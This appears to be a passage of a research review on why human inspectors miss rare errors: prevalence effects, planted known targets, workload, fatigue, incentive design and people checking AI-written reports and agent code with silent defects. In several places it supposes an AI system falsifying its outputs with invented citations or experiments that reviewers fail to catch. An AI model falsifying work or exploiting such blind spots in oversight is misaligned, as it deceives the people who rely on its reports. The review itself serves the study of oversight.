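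Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, proposed that in many of the misses, people noticed the rare target but had already pressed the wrong key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among pictures of toys, clothes and other objects, and let ten of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. The ten without this option missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 19% when one in ten did and 31% when one in fifty did. Those who could correct themselves missed 4%, 10% and 10%.

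Even with corrections, misses rose from 4% to 10%, and with only ten people per group, the experiment can't show that corrections removed the effect entirely. Slips are also a less plausible explanation for misses in slow, careful work. Participants took less than three seconds per display on average, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, so Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity explained many missed diagnoses.

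Their data also show that misses can triple without a loss of discrimination. Among the participants who couldn't correct their answers, false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.06% as the tools became rarer. The average rates give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three base rates, while c rises from 0.6 to 1.4. Each false-alarm rate comes from only a few errors, so the close match in d′ is partly luck.

### Cancers slipped into a clinic's work

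It is hard to test whether the effect occurs among experts doing their real jobs, because researchers rarely know which cases in a day's work are positive. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, solved this problem by adding cases with known answers to the work of a hospital's breast-screening service. They chose 50 mammograms with a visible cancer and 50 from women who had stayed free of cancer for at least two years. They gave each case a fictitious name and number and added the cases slowly over nine months.

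The insertions raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience took part, and each inserted case was read by one of them. They had agreed to be in a study, but none reported recognising an inserted case as out of place. They learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report on it.

Nine months after the last insertion, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. They knew this was a study, and half of the cases showed cancer.

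| | Clinic (about 1% cancer) | Laboratory (50% cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so experts from the same practice could see them. The result held when Evans and colleagues removed any case that a radiologist had already read in the clinic, so memory does not explain it.

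The radiologists' lower d′ in the clinic suggests that they were worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue there, but this is uncertain. The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant, and the clinic's false alarm rate comes from only 50 normal cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. If the true rate was 11%, d′ in the clinic was 1.75, almost the same as in the laboratory. There is much stronger evidence that the radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic.

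The two settings differed in more than the base rate. In the clinic, the radiologists had their usual workload and believed each patient was real, whereas nobody's treatment depended on the laboratory readings. Evans and colleagues argue that the higher stakes should have made the radiologists try harder in the clinic, so motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses. Interruptions or time pressure might explain some of them. A fully matched comparison would be impractical, because radiologists would notice if half their patients suddenly had cancer, and a laboratory study with a 1% base rate would need thousands of normal cases.

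Under the cost formula, the threshold should be higher when targets are rare. The radiologists raised theirs only slightly, from a likelihood ratio of about 0.6 in the laboratory to 1.2 in the clinic. If the costs of both errors had stayed the same, the change in base rate would have justified raising it about 99-fold. Perhaps the radiologists reacted too little to the base rate, or gave a miss far more weight when they thought a patient's life depended on it. Even a small increase in the threshold is associated with many more missed cancers.

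### Why some laboratory studies found no effect

In *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (2003), David Gur and colleagues found that changing the share of cases with disease did not change radiologists' AUC, according to Evans and colleagues. This looks like the opposite result, but AUC stays the same if readers only become more reluctant to report what they see. Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that the readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits this reluctance.

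The mammogram results show how much a shift in criterion could change error rates. Suppose the radiologists had a d′ of 1.58 in both settings, midway between the two estimates, and only their criterion changed. Misses would rise from 14% to 26% and false alarms would fall from 31% to 17%, while the AUC stayed at 0.87. The change in criterion would then account for about 12 of the 18 percentage points by which misses increased. Gur's result is therefore compatible with the extra misses in the clinic.

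A shift in threshold can't explain every null result. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment in which the miss rate itself did not rise when targets were rarer, even among novices. People made few errors overall, so the task may have been too easy to show an effect. If so, the prevalence effect should be strongest in ambiguous cases, such as good forgeries, where a small change in the threshold can change the answer.

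Rarity can also make people less strict about what counts as a target. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, contrasts the usual rise in misses with experiments in which people widened a category as clear examples became scarce. A reviewer who stops seeing outright fabrications might start flagging minor exaggerations instead. Cox investigates whether feedback determines which effect occurs. Reviewers of AI output often get little feedback, so their reaction is hard to predict, although most of the evidence points to more misses.

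### Rare deepfakes

The effect also occurs with deepfakes. In *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024) had people judge whether silent 12-second videos of faces were fake and told them after each answer whether it was right. Half the videos were fake for about 180 people, and a fifth were fake for another 180 or so.

When fakes were less common, the hit rate fell from 73% to 55% and the false-alarm rate fell from 28% to 16%. The change in d′, from 1.29 to 1.19, was not significant, but the threshold c rose from about 0 to 0.48. This is clear evidence that the threshold shifted, because the base rate was the only planned difference between the groups and both groups were fairly large. Participants still flagged more videos than would maximize their number of correct answers. With a d′ of 1.19 and one fake in five videos,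 the c that maximizes correct answers is about 1.2.

The participants were members of the public and had constant feedback, which reviewers at work rarely get. One fake in five is also a much higher rate than most workplaces would consider rare. The experiment shows that viewers respond to the base rate of fakes, but not how many they would miss if only 1% or 0.1% of items were fake.

The best evidence from such low base rates comes from a baggage-screening game. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by its players. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted these 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

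Some of that gap could be because players had little practice at recognising the rarest items. These base rates were also for single items, and bags with any illegal item were more common. But inspectors of AI output face a similar situation, since each kind of falsification is rarer than falsification as a whole. Mitroff and Biggs give an example from breast screening, where about 0.5% of women have cancer but one particular sign of it appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases.

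Most of the direct evidence is about images and video. Nobody seems to have given qualified reviewers the same falsified AI reports at a high and a low base rate, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Reading a report takes longer than screening a bag and involves reasoning as well as search, so the size of the effect for reports is unknown. But reviewers must still decide how much suspicion justifies a flag, and there is no obvious reason to expect that threshold to stay the same when falsified reports are rare.

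### Remedies that failed

Warning people that targets will be rare does not solve the problem. Fleck and Mitroff told their participants that tools would be rare and urged them not to answer "absent" automatically, yet those without a correction key still missed 31% of the rarest ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several other remedies that failed: showing people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at, making them wait before answering, and splitting the display into two halves shown one after the other. Filming people made them better at finding targets in general, but rare targets remained harder to find than common ones.

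The prevalence effect disappeared when researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. But people then pick something in every display, even though most contain no target. When another team added a second step, asking people whether the item they had picked was a target, the effect came back. The experiments suggest that people can often find the best candidate but reject it because they don't expect a target. Asking an inspector to name the most doubtful claim in every AI report might therefore reveal suspicions that a yes-or-no question would not, though someone would then need to check the claim.

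Lowering the threshold for calling an output fake catches more fakes, but when fakes are very rare, it adds many false alarms for each extra fake caught. In the deepfake experiment, people who saw more fakes had a hit rate 18 percentage points higher and a false-alarm rate 12 points higher. Among 10,000 outputs with 10 fakes, the same differences would mean catching about 1.8 more fakes and raising about 1,200 more false alarms. The lower threshold is worthwhile only if missing one fake does more harm than about 670 false alarms.

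### Bursts of frequent targets and planted fakes

Wolfe and colleagues tested seven possible remedies in 2007, and only one increased the detection of rare targets. That remedy interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they were right. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the bursts also raised the false-alarm rate, so at least part of the gain probably came from a lower threshold for reporting a target.

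Becker and colleagues compared such bursts with known targets scattered through the work. They asked 102 students to look for a T among misshapen Ls, with a T in a tenth of the displays. In one part of the experiment, half the students got a burst of 50 extra displays, half of which had a T. The other students got 50 extra displays that all had a T, spread among the ordinary ones. Both groups received feedback only on the extra displays. Both methods improved detection of the ordinary targets by a similar amount, and false alarms did not rise significantly.

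Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets help people distinguish targets from other items, rather than lower their threshold for reporting one. The false-alarm rates are weak evidence for this because they were already near 1%, where a lower threshold would barely change them. Eye tracking in a later experiment with 32 students provides better support. Planted targets raised the hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6%, and the share of targets that people never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. The students looked sooner at items that resembled the targets planted most often, but they did not inspect more items.

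A further experiment indicated that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone. If so, an organisation would have to plant many fakes. The scattered targets in the first experiment raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. Reaching 25% in a queue of 10,000 outputs with 10 fakes would take about 3,320 planted fakes, which would add about a third to the reviewers' work. Planting about 90 would raise the share only to 1%. Cancers made up roughly that share of cases in the clinic during the mammogram study, and the radiologists still missed 30% of them. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether they would have missed more without the inserted cases.

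Short bursts of cases with many targets may give the same benefit with less effort, if the benefit lasts. Wolfe suggested in Scientific American that radiologists could warm up on a set of cases with many cancers before starting their normal work. By 2016, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, this had worked in the laboratory and had some support from airports, but was still untested in radiology. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did no better than having two people screen each image.

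Airports already plant known targets on a large scale. Many countries require *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners who report it learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain. The system is mainly for training and monitoring, though it may also help screeners find real weapons. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could insert cases in the same way to measure how many cancers their radiologists miss.

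### What feedback on known cases can correct

Planted items can also be used to correct inspectors' answers afterwards. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using a commercial platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Companies use the labelled images to train AI. The 290 participants looked for cancerous blood cells. Two thirds of the images were ordinary work without feedback, and 20% of these showed cancer. The other third were planted images with known answers, and participants received feedback on them. In some contests 20% of the planted images showed cancer, and in others 50% did.

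When more of the known images contained cancers, people missed fewer cancers in their ordinary work but raised more false alarms, which resembles a shift in threshold. An organisation can therefore influence how suspicious its reviewers are by choosing the examples on which they get feedback, even if the real base rate stays the same.

Some participants gave a probability that each cell was cancerous instead of a yes or no. With probabilities, the organisation can choose the threshold later, based on how harmful each kind of error is. Epping and colleagues used the images with known answers to correct each person's tendency to give probabilities that were too high or too low. They then averaged nine people's estimates for each image and corrected the average in the same way. In contests where 20% of the known images showed cancer, this procedure missed about 9% of cancers and raised false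 alarms on about 3% of healthy cells, while simple yes-or-no votes missed 28% of cancers.

The last correction was essential, because when Epping and colleagues corrected only the individual estimates, people missed nearly 60% of the cancers and averaging their answers hardly helped. A likely reason is that weak evidence of something uncommon rarely justifies a probability above 50%, the cutoff for calling a cell cancerous. Averaging nine estimates below 50% gives another estimate below 50%, even if the nine people's suspicions together are strong evidence of cancer.

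Majority votes can make the prevalence effect worse. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51.1% of cancerous cells when a tenth of the images showed one, and majority votes among seven students missed more. If three independent reviewers each have a 40% chance of catching a fake, the chance that at least two catch it is only 35%. A team whose members miss most fakes should therefore not require a majority before it investigates.

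Planted fakes work only if they resemble the real ones. In another experiment by Becker and colleagues, students looked for two different letters. When all the planted targets were one letter, detection of that letter improved most, and detection of the other did not improve. When a fifth of the planted targets were the second letter, detection of the second letter improved a little. Airport screeners know roughly what guns look like, but a review team may not know how an AI system will falsify its work. If the team plants only invented citations, its reviewers may get better at finding those and still overlook a made-up experiment.

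## How time, volume and fatigue limit what inspectors catch

Planted fakes take up reviewers' time, and so does everything else in the queue. If V outputs arrive in a week and each takes L hours to check properly, a team with C hours of reviewing time can keep up only if

V × L ≤ C

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) applies the limit on inspectors' time to patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit work and AI has made submissions easy to write. A team that receives twice as much work as it can check must either pass half of it unread or spend half as long on each item. Either way, it will probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

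If a team inspects V outputs, a share p of which are false, and detects a share d of the false ones, it catches Vpd and misses Vp(1 − d). Suppose 10,000 outputs include 10 false ones and the reviewers catch 75% of them. If the volume doubles and the extra work lowers detection to 60%, 8 false outputs get through instead of 2 or 3. But the reviewers also catch 12 instead of 7 or 8, so a manager who sees only the catches might think inspection had improved.

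More accurate AI doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In Naito's example, an agency receives three times as many applications while better screening halves the error rate, and harmful approvals still rise by half.

### Why hiring only postpones overload

Naito assumes that the load, V × L, grows by a fixed percentage each year, while hiring and training add a fixed amount of capacity each year. The load then overtakes capacity in finite time, however much spare capacity there was at the start. If the load starts at W₀ and grows at rate g, and capacity starts at C₀ and grows each year by a fraction a of that starting value, the overload begins at the time t that satisfies

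t = [ln(C₀/W₀) + ln(1 + at)] / ln(1 + g)

The time until overload grows only with the logarithm of capacity, so adding capacity delays overload only a little. With load growing at 30% a year and no further hiring, doubling capacity postpones overload by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% would nearly double the time remaining. Naito therefore favours limits on how much each person may submit.

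The model is not calibrated to data. Naito cites a finding that authors who adopted language models produced 24% to 89% more papers, but this was a one-time rise among adopters, not an annual growth rate. There is no direct evidence that each item is taking longer to review. The conclusion also depends on capacity growing at a lower percentage rate than load. Naito thinks a human workforce could not keep pace, but tools that made each reviewer faster every year might change that, if the checks stayed reliable.

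Unlike a patent office, which can't slow down its applicants, an organisation that runs its own AI systems can slow them down to avoid the overload, but it may not want to. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which computing keeps lowering the cost of producing work, while human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. They argue that firms then find it profitable to release unverified work. Their argument is also theoretical, but the pressure it describes is visible in the use of AI agents. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agents produce intermediate steps faster than a person can meaningfully review them. Users approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention, which is known as "approval fatigue".

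### What faster reading costs

Radiologists have already had to speed up. By one count, they had 2.9 images to read per minute of the working day in 1999 and 16.1 in 2010.

In one experiment, five radiologists each reported on 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal pace and on 12 others of similar difficulty at twice that pace. They made 6 major misses in 60 scans at normal speed and 16 in 60 at double speed. Four of the five did worse when they hurried. Because they also read twice as many scans per hour, their major misses per hour rose more than fivefold.

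This pilot study recorded so few misses that the size of the effect is uncertain, though the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03). Misses alone can't show whether the hurried radiologists had become worse at telling abnormal from normal or only more reluctant to report what they saw.

How much hurrying reduces detection depends on how much time the reader had to begin with. In laboratory tests with chest X-rays, people missed more cancers when they saw an image for a second or less than when they saw it for at least four seconds. In some of the tests, though, four seconds was about as good as unlimited time. People noticed obvious cancers in a quarter of a second and sometimes missed faint ones however long they looked.

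*Computed tomographic colonography* found a similarly small benefit from extra time among radiologists looking for growths in CT scans of the bowel. They spent about half an hour on average on a scan they judged normal. Those who took 16% longer had a detection rate only about 1% higher. But the radiologists chose their own pace, and the slower ones may have differed from the faster ones in other ways.

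Such comparisons can even make slow reading look harmful. Yee, in *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume*, reports a study in which errors on brain and spine scans were associated with longer reading times and busier shifts. The longer times are more likely to reflect difficult scans, which take longer and produce more errors, than to result from the errors themselves, as the headline suggests. The double-speed experiment is better evidence about the effect of time, because the researchers set the pace and matched the difficulty of the scans.

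Patent examination is closer to the review of AI-written reports, since an examiner has to search for earlier inventions that the application may not mention. Naito cites research by Frakes and Wasserman on examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. After promotion, the examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Inexperience can't explain the decline, because they had more experience than before, though a promotion may change more than the hours. Under time pressure, the examiners let more applications through instead of rejecting those they couldn't check, as an inspector with a higher threshold for flagging would.

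### Attention during a long watch

Even with enough time for each item, an inspector's attention may decline during a session, which psychologists call a *vigilance decrement*. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, trace the idea to the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock for two hours and report whenever its hand jumped two positions instead of one. Their detection dropped after half an hour, and he recommended limiting such work to 30 minutes at a time.

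Later laboratory studies often found the same decline, and safety rules to limit it followed. EU airport security rules, for example, limit continuous viewing of baggage X-rays to 20 to 30 minutes. But by 2024 Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four studies that had looked for the decline in people doing their real jobs, and the results were mixed.

The strongest test came from breast screening in England, where two experts usually read each batch of about 35 women's mammograms in the same order. If attention fades, both will be least attentive at the end of the batch. In *Effect of using the same vs different order for second readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) had the second expert read some batches in reverse, so that at least one expert would be fresh for each woman. The trial included more than a million women and found no gain. The odds of detecting a cancer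 with reversed batches were 1.01 times those with the usual order (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.06).

The trial was a weak test of long sessions, because a batch of 35 takes only about 40 minutes at the average speed, but many experts read several batches in a row. The 2024 analysis used the same trial's data to follow 360 experts as they read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues again found no significant fall in detection. The experts' average time per woman fell from 74 seconds at the start to 55 seconds at the 200th, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Most of the recalls they avoided would have been false alarms.

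A modest decline is still possible. The estimated change in the odds of detecting a cancer was tiny for every five extra women, but the lower end of its confidence interval would mean a fall of about a fifth over 200 women. In Norwegian data on 610,104 women, radiologists' detections fell by 5% and their false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that in both countries the experts became more reluctant to recall women as a session went on, but no worse at recognising cancer. English experts' detections may have fallen less because they started with a lower threshold for recall, so the women they stopped recalling had only faint signs of disease.

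These experts may not have declined as Mackworth's observers did because a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it, while a jump of the clock's hand is over in a moment. The experts also chose when to take breaks, so anyone whose attention was slipping could stop. The results therefore don't show that they would have done as well if made to continue. In an airport study, 22 baggage screeners who controlled the timing of the images showed little sign of decline at a low or medium workload, but did decline at a high one.

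A person who reads AI-written reports at their own pace is in much the same position as the mammogram readers. Someone who monitors an AI agent and must stop a bad action before it takes effect is closer to Mackworth's observers, so the screening results are little reason for confidence in how well that person will perform.

### Fatigue at the end of a shift

Fatigue builds up over a working day or night, and a short break may not remove it. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reviews experiments in which radiologists read the same kind of images before and after work. In one, 40 radiologists and trainees looked for fractures, and their AUC fell from 0.885 before a day of clinical work to 0.852 after it. In the equal-width model, d′ falls from 1.7 to 1.5. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the hit rate would drop from about 52% to 43%.

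Night work seems to reduce accuracy more. In a study of 12 radiologists and trainees, diagnostic accuracy was 0.926 during the day and 0.806 on the morning after an overnight shift. In other studies, a day's work made trainees slightly worse at finding lung nodules but had no such effect on fully qualified radiologists. Twenty tired radiologists were as good at finding major fractures as 20 rested ones.

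Hospital records also point to more errors late in long shifts. Ruutiainen and colleagues compared trainees' first reports on 8,062 examinations with the final reports. The trainees worked shifts of more than ten hours, and the rate of major discrepancies was about 2% in the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. Hanna and colleagues studied 2.9 million examinations and also found more major discrepancies on longer and busier shifts. Neither study assigned cases to hours at random, so harder cases late in the day could explain part of the rise. The experiments make fatigue a plausible cause of the rest.

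### Why reliable AI makes attention expensive

A rested reviewer with plenty of time must still choose to make the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that getting reviewers to make that effort becomes more expensive as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they conclude that an organisation may rationally delay adopting a better system, forgo oversight and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

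An employer can't see how carefully a reviewer checks, so it pays a bonus for each output that turns out to be correct. A reviewer who submits the AI's answer unchecked still earns the bonus whenever the AI is right, so checking can increase the reviewer's earnings only when the AI is wrong. Suppose that a proper check takes effort the reviewer values at $5 and catches 80% of errors. The check is worth making only if the error rate × 0.8 × the bonus is more than $5.

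| AI error rate | Bonus needed per correct output |
|---|---|
| 10% | $62.50 |
| 1% | $625 |
| 0.1% | $6,250 |

Since nearly every output is correct, the employer has to pay the bonus nearly every time. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that for any bonus of this kind, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Paying only on a random selection of outputs doesn't help, because the bonus has to be larger to make up for the smaller chance of a check. Even under more elaborate rules, if pay depends only on whether the final outputs are correct, the expected payment grows without limit as p approaches zero, though possibly much more slowly.

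These proofs don't cover every way of paying people. For example, an employer could pay reviewers only when they correct a real error. At an error rate of 0.1%, the bounty would have to be $6,250, but the employer would pay it only about once in 1,250 outputs, an average of $5 per output. However, someone would have to confirm each correction, and few people would want a job where most of their pay depended on such rare events.

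Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors and paying a bonus for catching them. The reward for effort then depends on how many errors the employer plants, not on how many the AI makes. If 5% of outputs contained a planted error, the reviewer in the example would need a bonus of just $125 per catch, however reliable the AI became. Planted fakes helped people notice rare targets in the previous section, while here they give people a reason to look. They work only if reviewers can't tell them from ordinary outputs, since otherwise reviewers could check only the planted ones.

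The theory assumes that reviewers care only about pay and effort, which is too pessimistic for many professionals. The mammogram readers, for example, got no bonus for each cancer they found. But in some experiments, people did put in less effort when an AI seemed reliable. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found this in online fact-checking when the AI gave a confident prediction. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job applications. Recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a poorer AI or none.

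### A glance at everything or a close look at a sample

A team that can't check everything properly can look briefly at every output or check a random sample thoroughly. Take 10,000 outputs with 10 fakes, and suppose that a thorough check takes 30 minutes and never misses. In 100 hours, the team could check 200 outputs. Each fake has a 2% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is

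1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

If the thorough check missed 30% of fakes, the same share of diseased films that Garland's radiologists missed, the chance of catching a fake would be 13%.

The same 100 hours would allow 36 seconds for each of the 10,000 outputs, but that leaves no time to follow up on flags. If reviewers flag 5% of sound outputs and check every flagged output thoroughly, the team can review only about 2,860 outputs, and checking false alarms takes more than 70 of the 100 hours. The table compares the two policies, using the equal-width model's hit rates for the brief look.

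| Use of 100 hours | Outputs examined | Average number of fakes found | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough check of a random sample | 200 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Brief look, d′ of 0 (hit rate 5%) | 2,860 | 0.1 | 13% |
| Brief look, d′ of 0.51 (hit rate 13%) | 2,860 | 0.4 | 32% |
| Brief look, d′ of 1.35 (hit rate 38%) | 2,860 | 1.1 | 68% |

When fakes are rare, the brief look finds more of them per hour if

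hit rate − false-alarm rate > time for a brief look / time for a thorough check

In this example the right-hand side is 2%, so a brief look works better even if reviewers are only slightly better than chance. It is the better policy when fakes have visible flaws and each one that gets through does serious harm. But nobody knows what d′ people can reach in 36 seconds on an AI-written report, and for some fakes it may be zero. The peer reviewers who judged altered western blots could not tell them from authentic ones at all, and Topaz's false reference seemed real until someone looked it up. For fakes like these, brief looks waste time, and a thorough check of a few outputs finds more.

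Random checks also let the team estimate how common fakes are, which it can't do from a brief look unless it already knows how many fakes such a look misses. But a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If all 200 sampled outputs prove sound, the team can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1.5% of outputs are fake, so there could still be nearly 150 fakes among the 10,000. If there were 10 fakes, the team would need to check about 2,590 outputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one, which would take almost 1,300 hours.

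Sampling works much better when fakes are common. If 100 of the 10,000 outputs were fake, a sample of 200 would have an 87% chance of including at least one. Repeating the check also helps. A team that receives 10,000 outputs with 10 fakes every week, and thoroughly checks 200 of the outputs, has an 87% chance of finding at least one fake within ten weeks. By then about 100 fakes will have arrived, and nearly all will have gone through unchecked. That may be acceptable if the team can trace and correct the earlier fakes once it knows something is wrong, but not if a single fake can do irreversible damage.

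## People checking AI answers, code and agents' work

A thorough check of a small sample is worthwhile only if it finds most of the errors. For written work, the best measurements of how many it finds come from tests of *peer reviewers*, specialists who read manuscripts closely for scientific journals and report their faults. Researchers planted errors in manuscripts and counted how many the reviewers found. The results give a human baseline for the review of AI-written reports.

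### Planted errors in journal manuscripts

In a trial published in 1998, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the medical journal BMJ was about to publish, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on an average of two weaknesses. According to *Peer review* by Smith (1997), who edited the BMJ at the time, nobody found more than five and 16% found none.

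Godlee tested whether reviewers do better when the authors' names are hidden or when the reviewers have to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference. One group of reviewers didn't know they were in a study, and they found a similar number of weaknesses to the other groups.

A reviewer in this trial had about a 25% chance of noticing any particular weakness, but 84% noticed at least one of the eight. An AI-written report with many false claims is therefore much more likely to arouse suspicion than one with a single false claim. The reviewers also seem to have differed in ability, because 16% found no weaknesses, and only about 10% would have if everyone had had the same 25% chance of noticing each one.

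The BMJ later ran a larger trial, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008). It sent 607 reviewers the same three papers over several months, with nine major and five minor errors of method in each. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. They most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper had noticed it, compared with less than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection.

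Some of the reviewers received training between the first and second papers, either at a workshop or from a package they studied alone. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, report that the two trained groups then found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, against 2.13 in the untrained group. Six months later, there was no evidence of a benefit. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection (92% and 84%, against 76%), perhaps because they had found more errors or because they had become more critical in general. The trial can't distinguish these explanations because it included no sound papers that reviewers could reject by mistake.

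*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled this trial with three others, 616 reviewers in all, and found no effect of training, feedback and mentoring on the quality of their reports. The estimate was imprecise and concerned report quality, not the number of errors found. Still, a short course is unlikely to get a reviewer who finds a third of the errors to find most of them.

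The reviewers in the training trial spent nearly two hours on a manuscript on average, so lack of time doesn't obviously explain their low scores. They may have noticed more errors than they reported, for example because they had already found enough to reject the paper. But a careful reader could find the planted errors in the manuscript itself, which isn't true of invented data. Smith lists an inability to detect fraud among the known faults of peer review, so reviewers would probably catch fewer falsified results than faulty methods.

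### Programmers and a coding agent

Code is easier to check than a manuscript in one respect, because the inspector can run it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people use this advantage. Each of 36 participants, all with at least basic Python skills, was given six short programming tasks and an AI agent that wrote the code. One task was to add up what each club member owed after charges, refunds and cancellations.

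The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Its code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it failed the supplied checks, with a comment that pointed out the fault. In the last two, it passed the checks but contained a *silent defect*, an error the checks did not cover. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They moved on when the checks passed and they were satisfied. They knew from the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee correct code.

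Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The table shows how far they got with each one.

| What participants did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the given example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible error, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
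| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

An inspector only has to flag an error, not repair it. If the four defects that participants recognised but didn't fix count as hits, the hit rate is 45%. Dissanayake and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for the tasks with correct code, so d′ can't be calculated.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than trust the checks, but what they did often could not have revealed the defect. In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example in the instructions or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests, which gave them a passing result but little idea of what the agent had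 checked.

Radiologists have usually looked at the abnormality they fail to report, whereas about four fifths of the programmers' failures occurred before they had produced any evidence of the defect. The comparison is loose because Dissanayake and colleagues judged from visible actions, and a participant may have read the faulty line without acting on it. Still, it suggests that programmers need help deciding what to test more than reminders to pay attention.

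### Skill, practice and confidence

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. The exact percentages mean little because participants rated their own skill and few were beginners or advanced, but the overall trend was statistically significant. Experience with AI agents had no such relationship with success, so people apparently don't learn to check agents' work by often delegating to them.

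Which defect participants faced mattered even more than their skill. Nine of 12 fixed the billing error, but only one fixed an error in a timetable program that merged two classes when one began just as the other ended. With different defects, the average could have been much higher or lower than 39%.

Participants did two rounds of three tasks and saw their results after the first round. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. The share who did some extra checking stayed at about 92%, while the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%, so participants seem to have checked better rather than more often. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap. Practice could also explain part of the improvement, since the study had no group without feedback. Reviewers at work seldom learn which errors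 they missed, so they may not improve in the same way.

Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had missed a defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left a defect in the code. In the second round, their average confidence was 4.22 when they had fixed the defect and 3.94 when they had not. They were about as confident after seeing their first-round results as before.

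People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were slightly more informative. Sixteen participants fixed only one of their two silent defects, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the one they fixed. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's tasks, because participants who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish successes from failures, and neither did general patterns of eye movement once the researchers compared each person's own tasks.

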